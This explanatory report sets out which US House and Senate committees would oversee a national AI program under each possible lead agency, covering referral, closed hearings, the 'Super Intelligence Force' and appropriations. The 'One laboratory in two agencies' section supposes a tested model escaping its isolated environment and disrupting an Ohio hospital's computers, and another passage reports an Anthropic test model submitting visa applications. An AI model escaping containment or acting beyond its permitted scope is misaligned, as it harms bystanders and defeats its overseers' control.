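# Congressional committees and the oversight of a national AI program

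## How does Congress divide the oversight of federal programs among its committees?

The United States Congress does most of its work in committees, which are groups of members who specialize in a subject, draft laws on it and oversee the federal agencies that carry those laws out. The House of Representatives and the Senate each have their own committees, chaired by members of that chamber's majority party. No full committee in either chamber is devoted specifically to artificial intelligence (AI). If the federal government ran a national program to build or control the most advanced AI systems, the existing committees would divide the work of writing its law, setting its budget and questioning its officials. The division would depend heavily on which agency led the program.

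Committee chairs will change when the 120th Congress begins on 3 January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The rules that divide work among committees are long-standing and change slowly.

### What a committee can do to an agency

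A federal agency gets most of its powers from statutes, so a committee can change an agency most thoroughly by rewriting its statute, but this is slow. A bill needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, published in the National Law Review, predicts that oversight will come before legislation in 2027 for that reason. Democrats will control the hearing calendar and the subpoenas, while President Trump keeps the veto until January 2029.

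Under the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025), the chair normally announces a hearing a week ahead, witnesses file written testimony two working days before they appear, and members of the two parties take turns questioning them for five minutes each. The chair can give each side a longer block of up to 30 minutes if the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) agrees. Members then have ten business days to submit further written questions. Five minutes is little time to find out why a complicated system failed, so much depends on the documents that committee staff have obtained beforehand.

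A subpoena is a legal order that a committee can use to get documents or witnesses an agency does not want to supply. Anyone who defies it risks being held in contempt of Congress. Committees have different rules on who may issue one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, noted in its May 2026 guide to the committees that the chair of Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, then Rand Paul, could issue subpoenas without the ranking member's consent. Ted Cruz, then chair of Senate Commerce, wanted the same power. The power belongs to the office, so a later Democratic chair would also have it unless the committee changed its rules.

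Members of the minority party don't chair committees, but they can still request information. House Democratic committee leaders, while in the minority, asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review. Companies can legally ignore such a letter, but Congress can make reporting mandatory by statute. It often does this with agencies, specifying which committees must receive the report and by what date.

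The Senate has additional influence over agencies because it approves the president's nominees for senior posts. Nominees normally appear before the committee that covers their agency, where senators extract promises from them. *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek, 2021) describes a 2007 agreement that sends most nominations for inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, first to the committee covering the agency's work and then to Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Nominees for about 300 lesser posts can skip committee unless a senator objects.

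Congress also oversees agencies through their budgets. It funds most of them one year at a time and can attach conditions, such as forbidding an agency to spend any of the money on a particular activity. Because these agencies need new funding every year, budget pressure is harder for them to wait out than a critical hearing.

### The kinds of committee

Congress authorizes and funds federal programs through different committees. An authorizing committee writes the law that creates an agency or program and sets its powers. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees do this for the Defense Department, chiefly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. The Appropriations Committees, one in each chamber, decide how much money each program may spend. A new program generally needs both authorization and funding, since an office without money can do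 very little.

*Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) illustrates the split with roads, which involve four committees even before any investigation. The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee handles road construction and maintenance, but the House rule that gives it this subject excludes appropriations. The Appropriations Committee sets the annual sum. Ways and Means, the tax-writing committee, handles revenue, and Energy and Commerce handles vehicle safety as a matter of consumer protection.

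The Constitution does not require the current division, in which one committee sets policy and another approves spending, and the House has reversed it before. According to the official notes to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rules of the House of Representatives*, the House gave all general spending bills to its Appropriations Committee in 1865, moved some of them to other committees in 1885, and returned them to Appropriations in 1920. From 1885 to 1920, the committees on military and naval affairs had authority over both policy and appropriations.

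Two committees oversee the whole executive branch: Oversight and Government Reform in the House, and Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in the Senate. House rules allow the Oversight committee to investigate any matter, including one under another committee's jurisdiction, but a bill on that matter would go to the other committee. A general oversight committee can therefore expose problems at almost any agency but can write legislation for relatively few.

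Each chamber can also create a select committee, by resolution, for a particular subject. Oleszek notes that most Senate select committees have been temporary, narrow and without authority over legislation. Such committees hold hearings and make recommendations, as a House select committee did in 2002 on the creation of the Department of Homeland Security. The two intelligence committees have "select" in their names, but they are permanent and write the annual law that authorizes the intelligence agencies. A joint committee has members from both chambers.

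Informal bodies, such as the House's bipartisan AI task force of 2024, rank below all of these. The task force had no power to report bills. According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who co-chaired it, its 24 members came from 20 House committees. That range is a rough measure of how widely the subject had already spread.

### Where jurisdiction comes from

A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which it may consider bills and conduct oversight. In the House, the main source is clause 1 of Rule X, which lists the permanent (standing) committees and the subjects assigned to each. The Armed Services entry, for example, has sixteen items, ranging from "common defense generally" to soldiers' homes and including scientific research in support of the armed services. The Congressional Research Service notes that most entries name policy areas and not the agencies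 that work in them. Some exceptions bear directly on an AI program. Armed Services is assigned "the Department of Defense generally", and Energy and Commerce is assigned "general management of the Department of Energy", so a House committee would already have jurisdiction over a program in either department.

The Senate's equivalent of House Rule X is Rule XXV. According to the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, the rule also grants each standing committee "leave to report by bill or otherwise", so a Senate committee can write its own bill without waiting for a senator to introduce one. Neither Rule X nor Rule XXV lists artificial intelligence as a subject, so committees must base any claim to it on older terms such as commerce, research and defense.

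The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 through S.Res. 400, and the House created its own on 14 July 1977 through H.Res. 658, whose terms now form clause 11 of House Rule X. In an unusual arrangement, the Senate resolution lets the Intelligence Committee demand its own turn to consider a bill that another committee has approved if the bill touches on intelligence matters. Other committees can do the same with an intelligence bill that touches on their subjects.

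The House can change its rules more easily than the Senate because it adopts new rules at the start of each Congress, while the Senate's rules carry over. A House majority could therefore revise Rule X on 3 January 2027, much as the House used its opening-day rules in January 2005 to establish the Committee on Homeland Security.

A committee's authority to oversee programs does not exactly match its authority to legislate on them. The Congressional Research Service describes legislative jurisdiction as the power to receive bills and report them to the chamber, and oversight jurisdiction as the power to review a matter through hearings and investigations. House rules require every standing committee to continually review the laws and programs within its subjects. Some committees interpret this requirement broadly, so two or three may investigate the same agency in the same month even though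 only one could amend its law.

### How a bill reaches a committee

Referral is the assignment of a newly introduced bill to one or more committees. Formally, the Speaker decides in the House and the presiding officer decides in the Senate, but in practice each chamber's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes the choice. The two chambers follow opposite principles for referral, and a 2026 bill is an extreme example of the House's approach.

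On 27 April 2026 Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). It combines more than 20 earlier proposals in six titles, including support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Rule XII directs the Speaker to ensure, as far as feasible, that every committee with jurisdiction over a provision of a bill can consider that provision, so the bill went to seven committees. The primary committee, which has jurisdiction over the main subject, was Science, Space, and Technology. The additional committees were Energy and Commerce, Agriculture, Oversight and Government Reform, Education and Workforce, Judiciary, and Ways and Means.

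Each of the seven committees receives the whole bill but may act only on the parts within its own subjects. If a committee recommends changes that go further, any of its members can object with a point of order. The primary committee can usually stop the bill by not reporting it, because the Speaker could set it a deadline but rarely does. Once it has reported, the Speaker normally gives the additional committees a deadline, after which the bill moves on without them. The Speaker can also refer the bill to another committee at that stage, always with a time limit (a "sequential" referral). Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 dies with the old Congress, and its sponsors must reintroduce it for a new referral.

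Before 1975, House rules did not allow a bill to go to more than one committee, even if it covered subjects belonging to several. A reform that took effect that year permitted multiple referral, and since 1995 the rules have required the Speaker to name a primary committee except in extraordinary circumstances.

Smaller AI bills go to fewer committees, though not always the same ones. On 23 July 2026 members introduced two bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. The FRONTIER Act would establish federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan, shows that the bill went first to Energy and Commerce and additionally to Science. Rule X gives Energy and Commerce jurisdiction over "interstate and foreign commerce generally", almost the same words as in the bill's official summary,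 and four of the bill's six sponsors appear on the committee's 2025 roster. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, went to the Homeland Security Committee. The bills went to different committees although they cover the same technology, which one treated as a matter of commerce and the other placed under a security department.

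The Senate normally refers a bill to one committee. Under Rule XVII of the *Standing Rules of the Senate*, the presiding officer settles disputes in favor of the committee with jurisdiction over the subject that "predominates", and senators can appeal. Oleszek explains that the predominant subject is generally the one a bill treats at greatest length. A forestry bill mostly about state and private land goes to Agriculture even if a few provisions cover federal forests, and one mostly about federal forests goes to Energy and Natural Resources. Revenue is the exception, because a bill with even a little tax language goes to the Finance Committee. Lieu and Obernolte's package went to seven House committees, including Ways and Means, possibly because it contained a tax provision. With such a provision, the whole package could have gone to Finance in the Senate, though that committee has no special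 jurisdiction over AI.

Senators occasionally send a bill to more than one committee by unanimous consent. In 1988 senators agreed that bills authorizing certain National Science Foundation programs would go to the committee now called Health, Education, Labor and Pensions and then to Commerce. A separate procedure, dating from 1977, lets the two party leaders jointly move to split a bill among committees, but as of 2021 no leaders appeared to have used it.

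The agency named in a Senate bill does not determine which committee receives it. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a program to evaluate advanced AI. The Senate sent the bill only to Commerce, Science, and Transportation, not to Energy and Natural Resources, which covers the Energy Department's national laboratories. This is a single case, but it follows from the Senate's rule of referring bills by subject. The choice of a lead agency would have more effect on which committee questions the program's officials and approves their nominations than on where each later Senate bill about the program goes.

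### What a national AI program could mean

In this report, a national AI program is a federally directed and funded effort to build or control frontier AI, whether one agency runs it, several agencies share it or contractors do the work. Committees would divide oversight differently depending on the program's purpose and structure.

The best-known proposal is for a crash program. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress chartered to advise it, published 32 recommendations on 19 November 2024. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that month that the top recommendation was for Congress to "establish and fund" a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human capabilities across all cognitive domains. The Manhattan Project was the secret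 wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

The proposal resembled the Manhattan Project more in name than in detail. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with funds for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the Pentagon give the project priority in obtaining supplies. Private firms would have done much of the building. The recommendation did not name a department to run the program, which is its most important omission for oversight. *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*, a journalist's essay published the same day, disputed the need for a race and called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

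A program could also build nothing. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department evaluate AI systems, and a government that went further might take custody of the most dangerous ones or decide who may operate them. The option furthest from building AI is a coordinating body with no laboratory, perhaps a White House office or a council of departments that sets priorities while each department keeps its own projects, staff and budget. Such a body would cost little to set up, but Congress might find it hard to oversee. The Future of Life Institute's guide places the White House science office under Senate Commerce and House Science, but those committees would have no general authority over the military or intelligence projects that the body was coordinating.

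As of early December 2026, the federal government has no publicly known single program to build frontier AI. Private companies build the leading American systems. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is a large federal effort, but it is narrower, applying AI to scientific research. Congress is still debating whether to have an AI committee. A classified program could exist without appearing in news reports.

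## Which committees would oversee a national AI program under each possible lead agency?

The lead agency is the department or office with primary responsibility for a program that several agencies share. The committees that already oversee the lead agency would also oversee a national AI program, because they write the agency's statutes, question its officials and, in the Senate, vote on its nominees. The plausible candidates are the Energy Department, the Defense Department, an intelligence agency, the Commerce Department and a White House office.

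The committee assignments below are current as of December 2026. The House will adopt new rules on 3 January 2027, but it customarily readopts the previous Congress's rules with specific amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*, so most of the assignments will probably survive. The two government-wide oversight committees could also investigate the program, whichever agency leads it. The House committee's subjects include "reorganizations in the executive branch", and the Senate committee has a duty to study the "efficiency, economy, and effectiveness" of every agency.

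### When committees close their hearings

House hearings are public by default. Under Rule XI, a committee can close one only by a recorded vote in open session, with a majority of its members present. The committee must find that the testimony would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information, or violate a law or a House rule. Senate Rule XXVI sets a similar test and lets a committee close its meetings on one subject for up to fourteen days.

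House members can sometimes enforce the House rule on the floor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, a committee member who objected in time to an improper hearing can raise the objection again there if the committee handled it improperly. That could delay the bill the hearing was about, but it doesn't help when the hearing was about a program, as most oversight hearings are.

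The House Intelligence Committee has a looser standard, under which a majority of the members present can close a hearing. But the work an agency does probably affects how open its hearings are more than the voting rule does. The head of a civilian laboratory can describe most of its work without revealing a secret, while an intelligence official may not be able to confirm that a program exists. Agencies that do both kinds of work often send the same witness to a public session and then to a closed one.

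### The Energy Department

The Energy Department already runs the Genesis Mission. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes an order directing the Secretary of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single AI platform. A program to build or test frontier AI could use the same laboratories.

In the House, those laboratories mostly fall under the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Rule X gives it jurisdiction over "all federally owned or operated nonmilitary energy laboratories" and "scientific research, development, and demonstration". The second, broader phrase helps cover an AI program, which is hard to describe as energy research. House Science would almost certainly oversee a new AI center at Oak Ridge or Argonne, both civilian laboratories.

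The House Committee on Energy and Commerce would still have a substantial share of the jurisdiction. House rules give it the general management of the Department of Energy and "national energy policy generally". House Science would therefore write the law for the research, while Energy and Commerce could question the Secretary about how the department was running it. Energy and Commerce would also have the better claim to any provision on electricity for the program's data centers.

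The Senate's Energy and Natural Resources Committee covers "energy policy" and "energy research and development", and it holds the confirmation hearing for the Secretary of Energy. It would have less authority over an AI program than over the department. Senate Commerce's jurisdiction over "science, engineering, and technology research and development and policy" fits AI much better, which may explain why Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went there. Energy and Natural Resources might therefore supervise officials who run an AI program under a statute from another committee.

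The National Nuclear Security Administration is a semi-autonomous agency inside the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. It owns three laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which have some of the government's most powerful computers. These fall outside House Science's jurisdiction over "nonmilitary" laboratories. House Armed Services has jurisdiction over "military applications of nuclear energy", and Senate Armed Services over "national security aspects of nuclear energy". The two committees authorize the agency's work every year in the NDAA. Senate Armed Services also handles the nomination of the agency's administrator.

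The department could therefore change the program's main authorizing committees by moving it from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, with the same Secretary in charge. House Science could dispute the Armed Services claim, because an AI model unrelated to warheads is not obviously a military application of nuclear energy. The move also would not shut out Energy and Commerce, which held a hearing in January 2007 on security failures at Los Alamos.

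Hearings on the civilian laboratories are normally open. For the nuclear weapons agency, committees usually discuss budgets and management in public and warhead designs in closed session. They would probably handle an AI program at that agency the same way, discussing the models' most dangerous capabilities in closed session.

### The Defense Department

Committees would have the fewest disputes over jurisdiction if the Defense Department led the program. House Rule X gives the Armed Services Committee jurisdiction over the whole department and its research, and the Senate Armed Services Committee oversees the department and "military research and development". Their jurisdiction covers building and using AI systems for the military, and would also cover contracts with private AI companies, since the department would be the customer.

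The Armed Services Committees also get more chances than most committees to change the law governing a program. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so a provision the committees regret can be repealed a year later. Civilian science agencies have no such annual law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized funds for the Energy Department's Office of Science and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for five years at once, through fiscal year 2027. An authorizing committee whose bill passes every year has much more practical influence over officials than one whose bill passes twice a decade, even if chamber rules treat the two as equals.

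The intelligence committees are the main ones that share jurisdiction with the Armed Services committees, and the overlap differs between the chambers. House Rule X assigns the Defense Department's "tactical intelligence and intelligence-related activities" to both Armed Services and the Intelligence Committee. The Senate resolution that created its Intelligence Committee excludes tactical military intelligence that serves "no national policymaking function". An AI system that sorted drone images for a brigade commander could therefore fall under two authorizing committees in the House and one in the Senate.

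Senior officials would testify in public at least some of the time. Each year the Armed Services Committees hold open hearings on the Defense Department's budget and plans, often followed by closed sessions on classified matters. The under secretary for research and engineering, a natural choice to run an AI program, needs Senate confirmation and gets a public hearing before the Senate Armed Services Committee.

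### An intelligence agency

House Rule X refers to the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence all matters relating to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and the National Intelligence Program, the combined budget for national-level intelligence. The committee also reviews these bodies' sources and methods "on an exclusive basis", which is unusual because the rule otherwise allows a lot of overlap between committees. A model trained on intercepted communications, or one that an agency used to break into foreign networks, would very likely count as a source or method, in which case other House committees would have no formal right to review how it worked.

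The Senate left more room for other committees. Its 1976 resolution gives the Intelligence Committee jurisdiction over the CIA and, since a later amendment, the DNI's office. It also preserves any other committee's right to study an intelligence activity that "directly affects" a matter within that committee's own jurisdiction. Senate Commerce could use that clause if an intelligence agency's AI program disrupted civilian telecommunications, but it would still have to persuade the agency to supply the documents.

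Oversight would also depend on which intelligence agency led the program. The CIA is independent of any department, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, is part of the Defense Department. The Armed Services and Intelligence Committees in both chambers would therefore be the authorizing committees for an AI program at the NSA. Separate limits on classified briefings would determine how many members of those committees learned of it.

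Most hearings would be closed, with regular exceptions for confirmation hearings and an annual public session on threats to the country. Jay Clayton, the current DNI, testified at a Senate Intelligence confirmation hearing on 15 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Intelligence officials sometimes testify publicly before other committees too. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) covers his 18 November testimony at a House Homeland Security hearing on worldwide threats, where lawmakers mostly wanted to discuss a week of flight groundings and banking failures. Clayton told them the outages came from maintenance and were "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack".

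House Homeland Security has a special duty under Rule X to review all government activities relating to homeland security. That is enough reason to invite Clayton, even though the committee does not write the law for his office. A public hearing of this kind can get a general assurance from an intelligence chief, but it is a poor way to examine a secret program because he can move any difficult question to a closed session, possibly before a different committee.

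### The Commerce Department

The two Commerce Department offices most relevant to AI answer to different committees in both the House and the Senate. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models and works with companies on voluntary standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips companies may export. A national AI program led by Commerce would probably involve both offices.

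House Rule X lists NIST under the Science Committee's jurisdiction. In the Senate, "standards and measurement" belongs to Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which also handles the nominations of the Secretary of Commerce and the NIST director. Export controls belong to Foreign Affairs in the House and to Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs in the Senate, which considers the nominee to run the export bureau. If the program regulated private companies, House Energy and Commerce would also have a claim through its jurisdiction over interstate commerce.

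Suppose NIST's center tested a model, found that it could help an attacker shut down a power grid, and told the export bureau, which then barred the developer from sending the model abroad. Both offices are in the same department, but House Science and Senate Commerce would oversee the test, while House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking would oversee the ban. If the bureau had instead done nothing for two months after the center's warning, each pair of committees would oversee only one of the two offices involved.

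Jurisdiction also affects access to documents. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps companies' license information confidential but makes it available to a committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" when the chair or ranking minority member asks. Few statutes give the minority this much access. The ranking member of Foreign Affairs can rely on this provision, but the ranking member of Science would have to argue that the committee has appropriate jurisdiction.

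Other committees take an interest when the subject is important enough. Lau and colleagues report a push in November 2026 to put stricter chip export controls into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which the Armed Services Committees handle. A dispute also arose that month over who would interview Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips that had ended up in China. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Rep. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the House Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, who complained that the committee's Republican chair had left it out of interviews set for 1 and 2 December. Himes argued that regular intelligence briefings made its members "uniquely positioned" to ask how buyers had evaded the controls. His argument is reasonable, but almost any committee could make a similar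 one about chips.

Hearings on NIST would normally be open. Those on export controls usually are too, with closed sessions when the evidence comes from intelligence agencies.

### A White House office

Congressional oversight of a White House office depends on whether Congress created the office. Congress established the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) by statute in 1976, and the Senate confirms its director after a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. The House Science Committee oversees OSTP as part of its general duty to review "nonmilitary research and development" across the government. Congress has already set up an office within OSTP to coordinate federal AI research, through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

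The National Security Council's staff need no Senate confirmation, and the president can reorganize them at will. Their head, the national security adviser, rarely testifies. The Justice Department has argued since 1971 that Congress cannot compel a president's closest advisers to appear at all. Federal district judges rejected the argument in 2008 and 2019, but both disputes ended in negotiated testimony, which left the question open.

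The president's science adviser usually holds two titles, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and assistant to the president. Congress can expect the director to testify about the office's programs, but an assistant can refuse to say what he advised the president. If one official held both roles in a national AI program, committees might spend much of each hearing finding out which role the official was acting in when he made a given decision.

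Officials from a White House office established by statute would normally testify at open hearings. If the office had no statute, the White House would decide whether to send anyone, and neither chamber's rules give such an office an obvious authorizing committee.

The table leaves out the two government-wide oversight committees, which could investigate the program under any lead agency, and the Appropriations Committees, whose subcommittees divide the budget in their own way.

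| Lead agency | House authorizer | Senate authorizer | Main shared claims | Hearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, civilian laboratories | Science, Space, and Technology | Energy and Natural Resources | House Energy and Commerce; Senate Commerce | Normally open |
| Energy, nuclear weapons agency | Armed Services | Armed Services | House Energy and Commerce; House Science for civilian research | Open on budgets, closed on weapons |
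| Defense Department | Armed Services | Armed Services | Intelligence committees, for intelligence work | Open, with closed sessions |
| CIA or DNI's office | Intelligence | Intelligence | Other Senate committees, for effects on their own subjects | Mostly closed |
| NSA | Intelligence and Armed Services | Intelligence and Armed Services | Few others | Mostly closed |
| Commerce, NIST | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | House Energy and Commerce, for rules on companies | Normally open |
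| Commerce, export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Armed Services, through the NDAA; Intelligence, on smuggling | Usually open |
| White House science office | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Few others | Normally open |
| White House staff without a statute | None | None | Committees of whichever agencies carry out the work | Rare |

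### The Super Intelligence Force

That table has no row for the federal government's actual coordinating body for AI, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Clayton chairs the group. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, a leaked charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

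Each of the four leaders also has a regular job, overseen by different committees. Clayton's office answers to the two intelligence committees and Michael's to the two Armed Services Committees. The FTC, as a consumer protection agency, answers mainly to House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce. Kupor's office answers to House Oversight and Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, because both cover the civil service. Each of these eight committees can therefore question one of the leaders about his own agency, but none has jurisdiction over the Force itself.

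The division of work inside the Force makes this awkward. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build a system through which AI companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

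If a company sent a warning and nobody acted on it, Armed Services could call Michael because he is a Pentagon official, though the system would mostly concern civilian companies. Energy and Commerce could claim jurisdiction over the companies through interstate commerce but has little authority over Michael. The Justice Department might also be involved, because it set up its own linked task force on 13 October. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes that group as the department's main contact with the Force, which would give the House and Senate Judiciary Committees grounds for oversight as well.

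The Force's legal basis is not entirely clear. ExecutiveGov says Trump's executive order of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", directed its formation, but other accounts of the order mention only terminology and definitions. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) gives the order's number as 14434 and says it instructs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents other than statutes. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no indication in the announcement of what authority the Force would have, and no role for it in enforcing the accord.

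Most of what is public about the Force's powers comes from its charter. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of Politico's reporting, says that Politico obtained a copy and that three people familiar with the discussions confirmed it was authentic. The charter gives the Force 120 days, but Wiles may extend that or transfer the Force's functions to another agency. If she moved the incident reporting system to the NSA, the intelligence committees would gain a claim to oversee it. If she moved it to NIST, House Science and Senate Commerce would. No committee would vote on the move unless it required a new law or new money.

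No published account of the charter mentions a duty to report to Congress, and no statute authorizes the Force. Hindustan Times reported that Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told CNN the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorization. As DNI, Clayton is legally required to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but collecting incident reports from American AI companies is not obviously an intelligence activity.

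The Force is probably exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires an advisory committee to file its charter with the congressional committees that oversee its agency before it meets, and to hold most of its meetings in public. The act exempts groups made up wholly of federal officials. The Force has two outside participants, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2005, in a case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. N1 describes the role of Rice and Sacks as giving advice.

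The September order required the president's science adviser, rather than the Force, to send Congress a proposed statutory definition of "super intelligence" and matching changes to existing laws within 60 days, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. That deadline fell on 28 November. Until Congress acts, the order applies the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to the new term, so the change of name should not by itself move any bill from one committee to another.

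The Force's own report had not appeared by 2 December 2026. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the 120 days began when the group adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. The report goes to Trump, who would decide whether Congress saw it. At the same meeting, the Force commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to study AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to Stan, the White House account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

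Members of Congress have meanwhile approached Clayton through hearings and letters. On 18 November, the day House Homeland Security questioned him about the outages, Senators Maria Cantwell (D-WA) and Mike Rounds (R-SD) wrote to him as chair of the Force. It was their second letter in recent weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026). In October they had asked for a national strategy on AI safety and cyber defense, and in November they asked for faster deployment of defensive AI tools and strong security standards for AI agents. Also on 18 November, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate minority leader, called for a team of intelligence professionals to test the official explanation of the outages and report to Congress by 1 December, according to The Vanguard USA.

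Clayton had no legal obligation to do what the letters or Schumer asked. Democratic chairs will be able to press harder after 3 January 2027, and any of the eight committees could try to subpoena the leader whose agency it oversees. The likely difficulty is that each leader could reasonably say a question about the Force belonged to one of the other three or to the White House. House Oversight and Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs are best placed to call all four together.

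### One laboratory in two agencies

Suppose a federal laboratory with a few hundred staff tests frontier AI models before release and measures how well they can break into computer networks. During one test, a model escapes its isolated environment and disrupts computers at an Ohio hospital. The laboratory's staff, equipment and methods are the same whether it belongs to the Energy Department or an intelligence agency.

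If the Energy Department ran the program at Oak Ridge, the director would probably work for the contractor that operates the site, as most national laboratory directors do. These directors regularly testify before Congress. Any member of House Science could question her in public, and so could any member of Energy and Commerce, which would have a second interest in the case because Rule X gives it "health and health facilities". In the Senate, Energy and Natural Resources could call her, and Senate Commerce could make a good case for doing so. If the House member whose district includes the Ohio hospital sat on any of the House committees with a claim to jurisdiction, including Oversight, he could ask her on camera how long the laboratory took to notify the hospital. She might decline to describe how the model got out. The committee could then vote to close the rest of the hearing, but the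 question and her refusal would already be public.

If the laboratory were in the CIA, jurisdiction would pass to the two intelligence committees, and the laboratory's director would normally answer to them in closed session. The CIA might classify her name, and in practice no member would question her in public. Members of the intelligence committees could ask the CIA director about the laboratory at the annual public hearing on threats, and he could offer to answer in private. The House Homeland Security Committee could invite the DNI and get an answer about as general as the one it got on the outages.

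A laboratory under the NSA would be somewhat more open than one under the CIA, because the Armed Services Committees would share oversight of it with the intelligence committees. The NSA's director, who by long practice also leads the military's Cyber Command, testifies publicly before the Armed Services Committees most years, though the head of a single laboratory under him ordinarily would not.

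The hospital's representative would lose the most from the move. Unless he sat on the Intelligence Committee, he would need a colleague there to ask the director his question in a closed session, and the colleague could not share a classified answer with him without the committee's permission.

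## How do the Appropriations Committees shape a program spread over many agencies?

If the testing laboratory in the last example moved from the Energy Department to the CIA, different authorizing committees would oversee it, but the House and Senate Appropriations Committees would still fund it. The Constitution bars agencies from spending money that Congress has not appropriated, so a national AI program would depend on these two committees whichever department ran it. Each committee has twelve subcommittees, which each write one of the twelve annual spending bills.

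### How appropriators direct an agency

Appropriators can give an agency a binding order by putting it in the text of a spending bill. The text can forbid a use of money, set a ceiling, or hold part of the money back. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9022* (2026), a bill to fund the Energy Department and the Army Corps of Engineers in fiscal year 2027, gives $7 million to the Army office that supervises the Corps but lets the office commit only 75 percent of it before sending the Appropriations Committees a budget report and a work plan. Appropriators could hold back money from an AI program in the same way until its managers delivered a safety plan.

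Most of the detail is in the report that accompanies each bill, sometimes called an explanatory statement. Reports are not law, so an agency can legally disregard them, but doing so risks annoying the appropriators who write its next budget. Holland & Knight's *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill* (2026) describes an early Senate version of the bill text that restricted the Energy Department's power to cancel awards that no longer fit its priorities. The final text dropped the restriction, and Congress instead used the report to tell the department not to cancel awards on those grounds, which is not legally binding. Congress can also make a report binding, as H.R. 9022 does for the Corps by requiring the Secretary of the Army to allocate money "solely in accordance with" the bill and its report.

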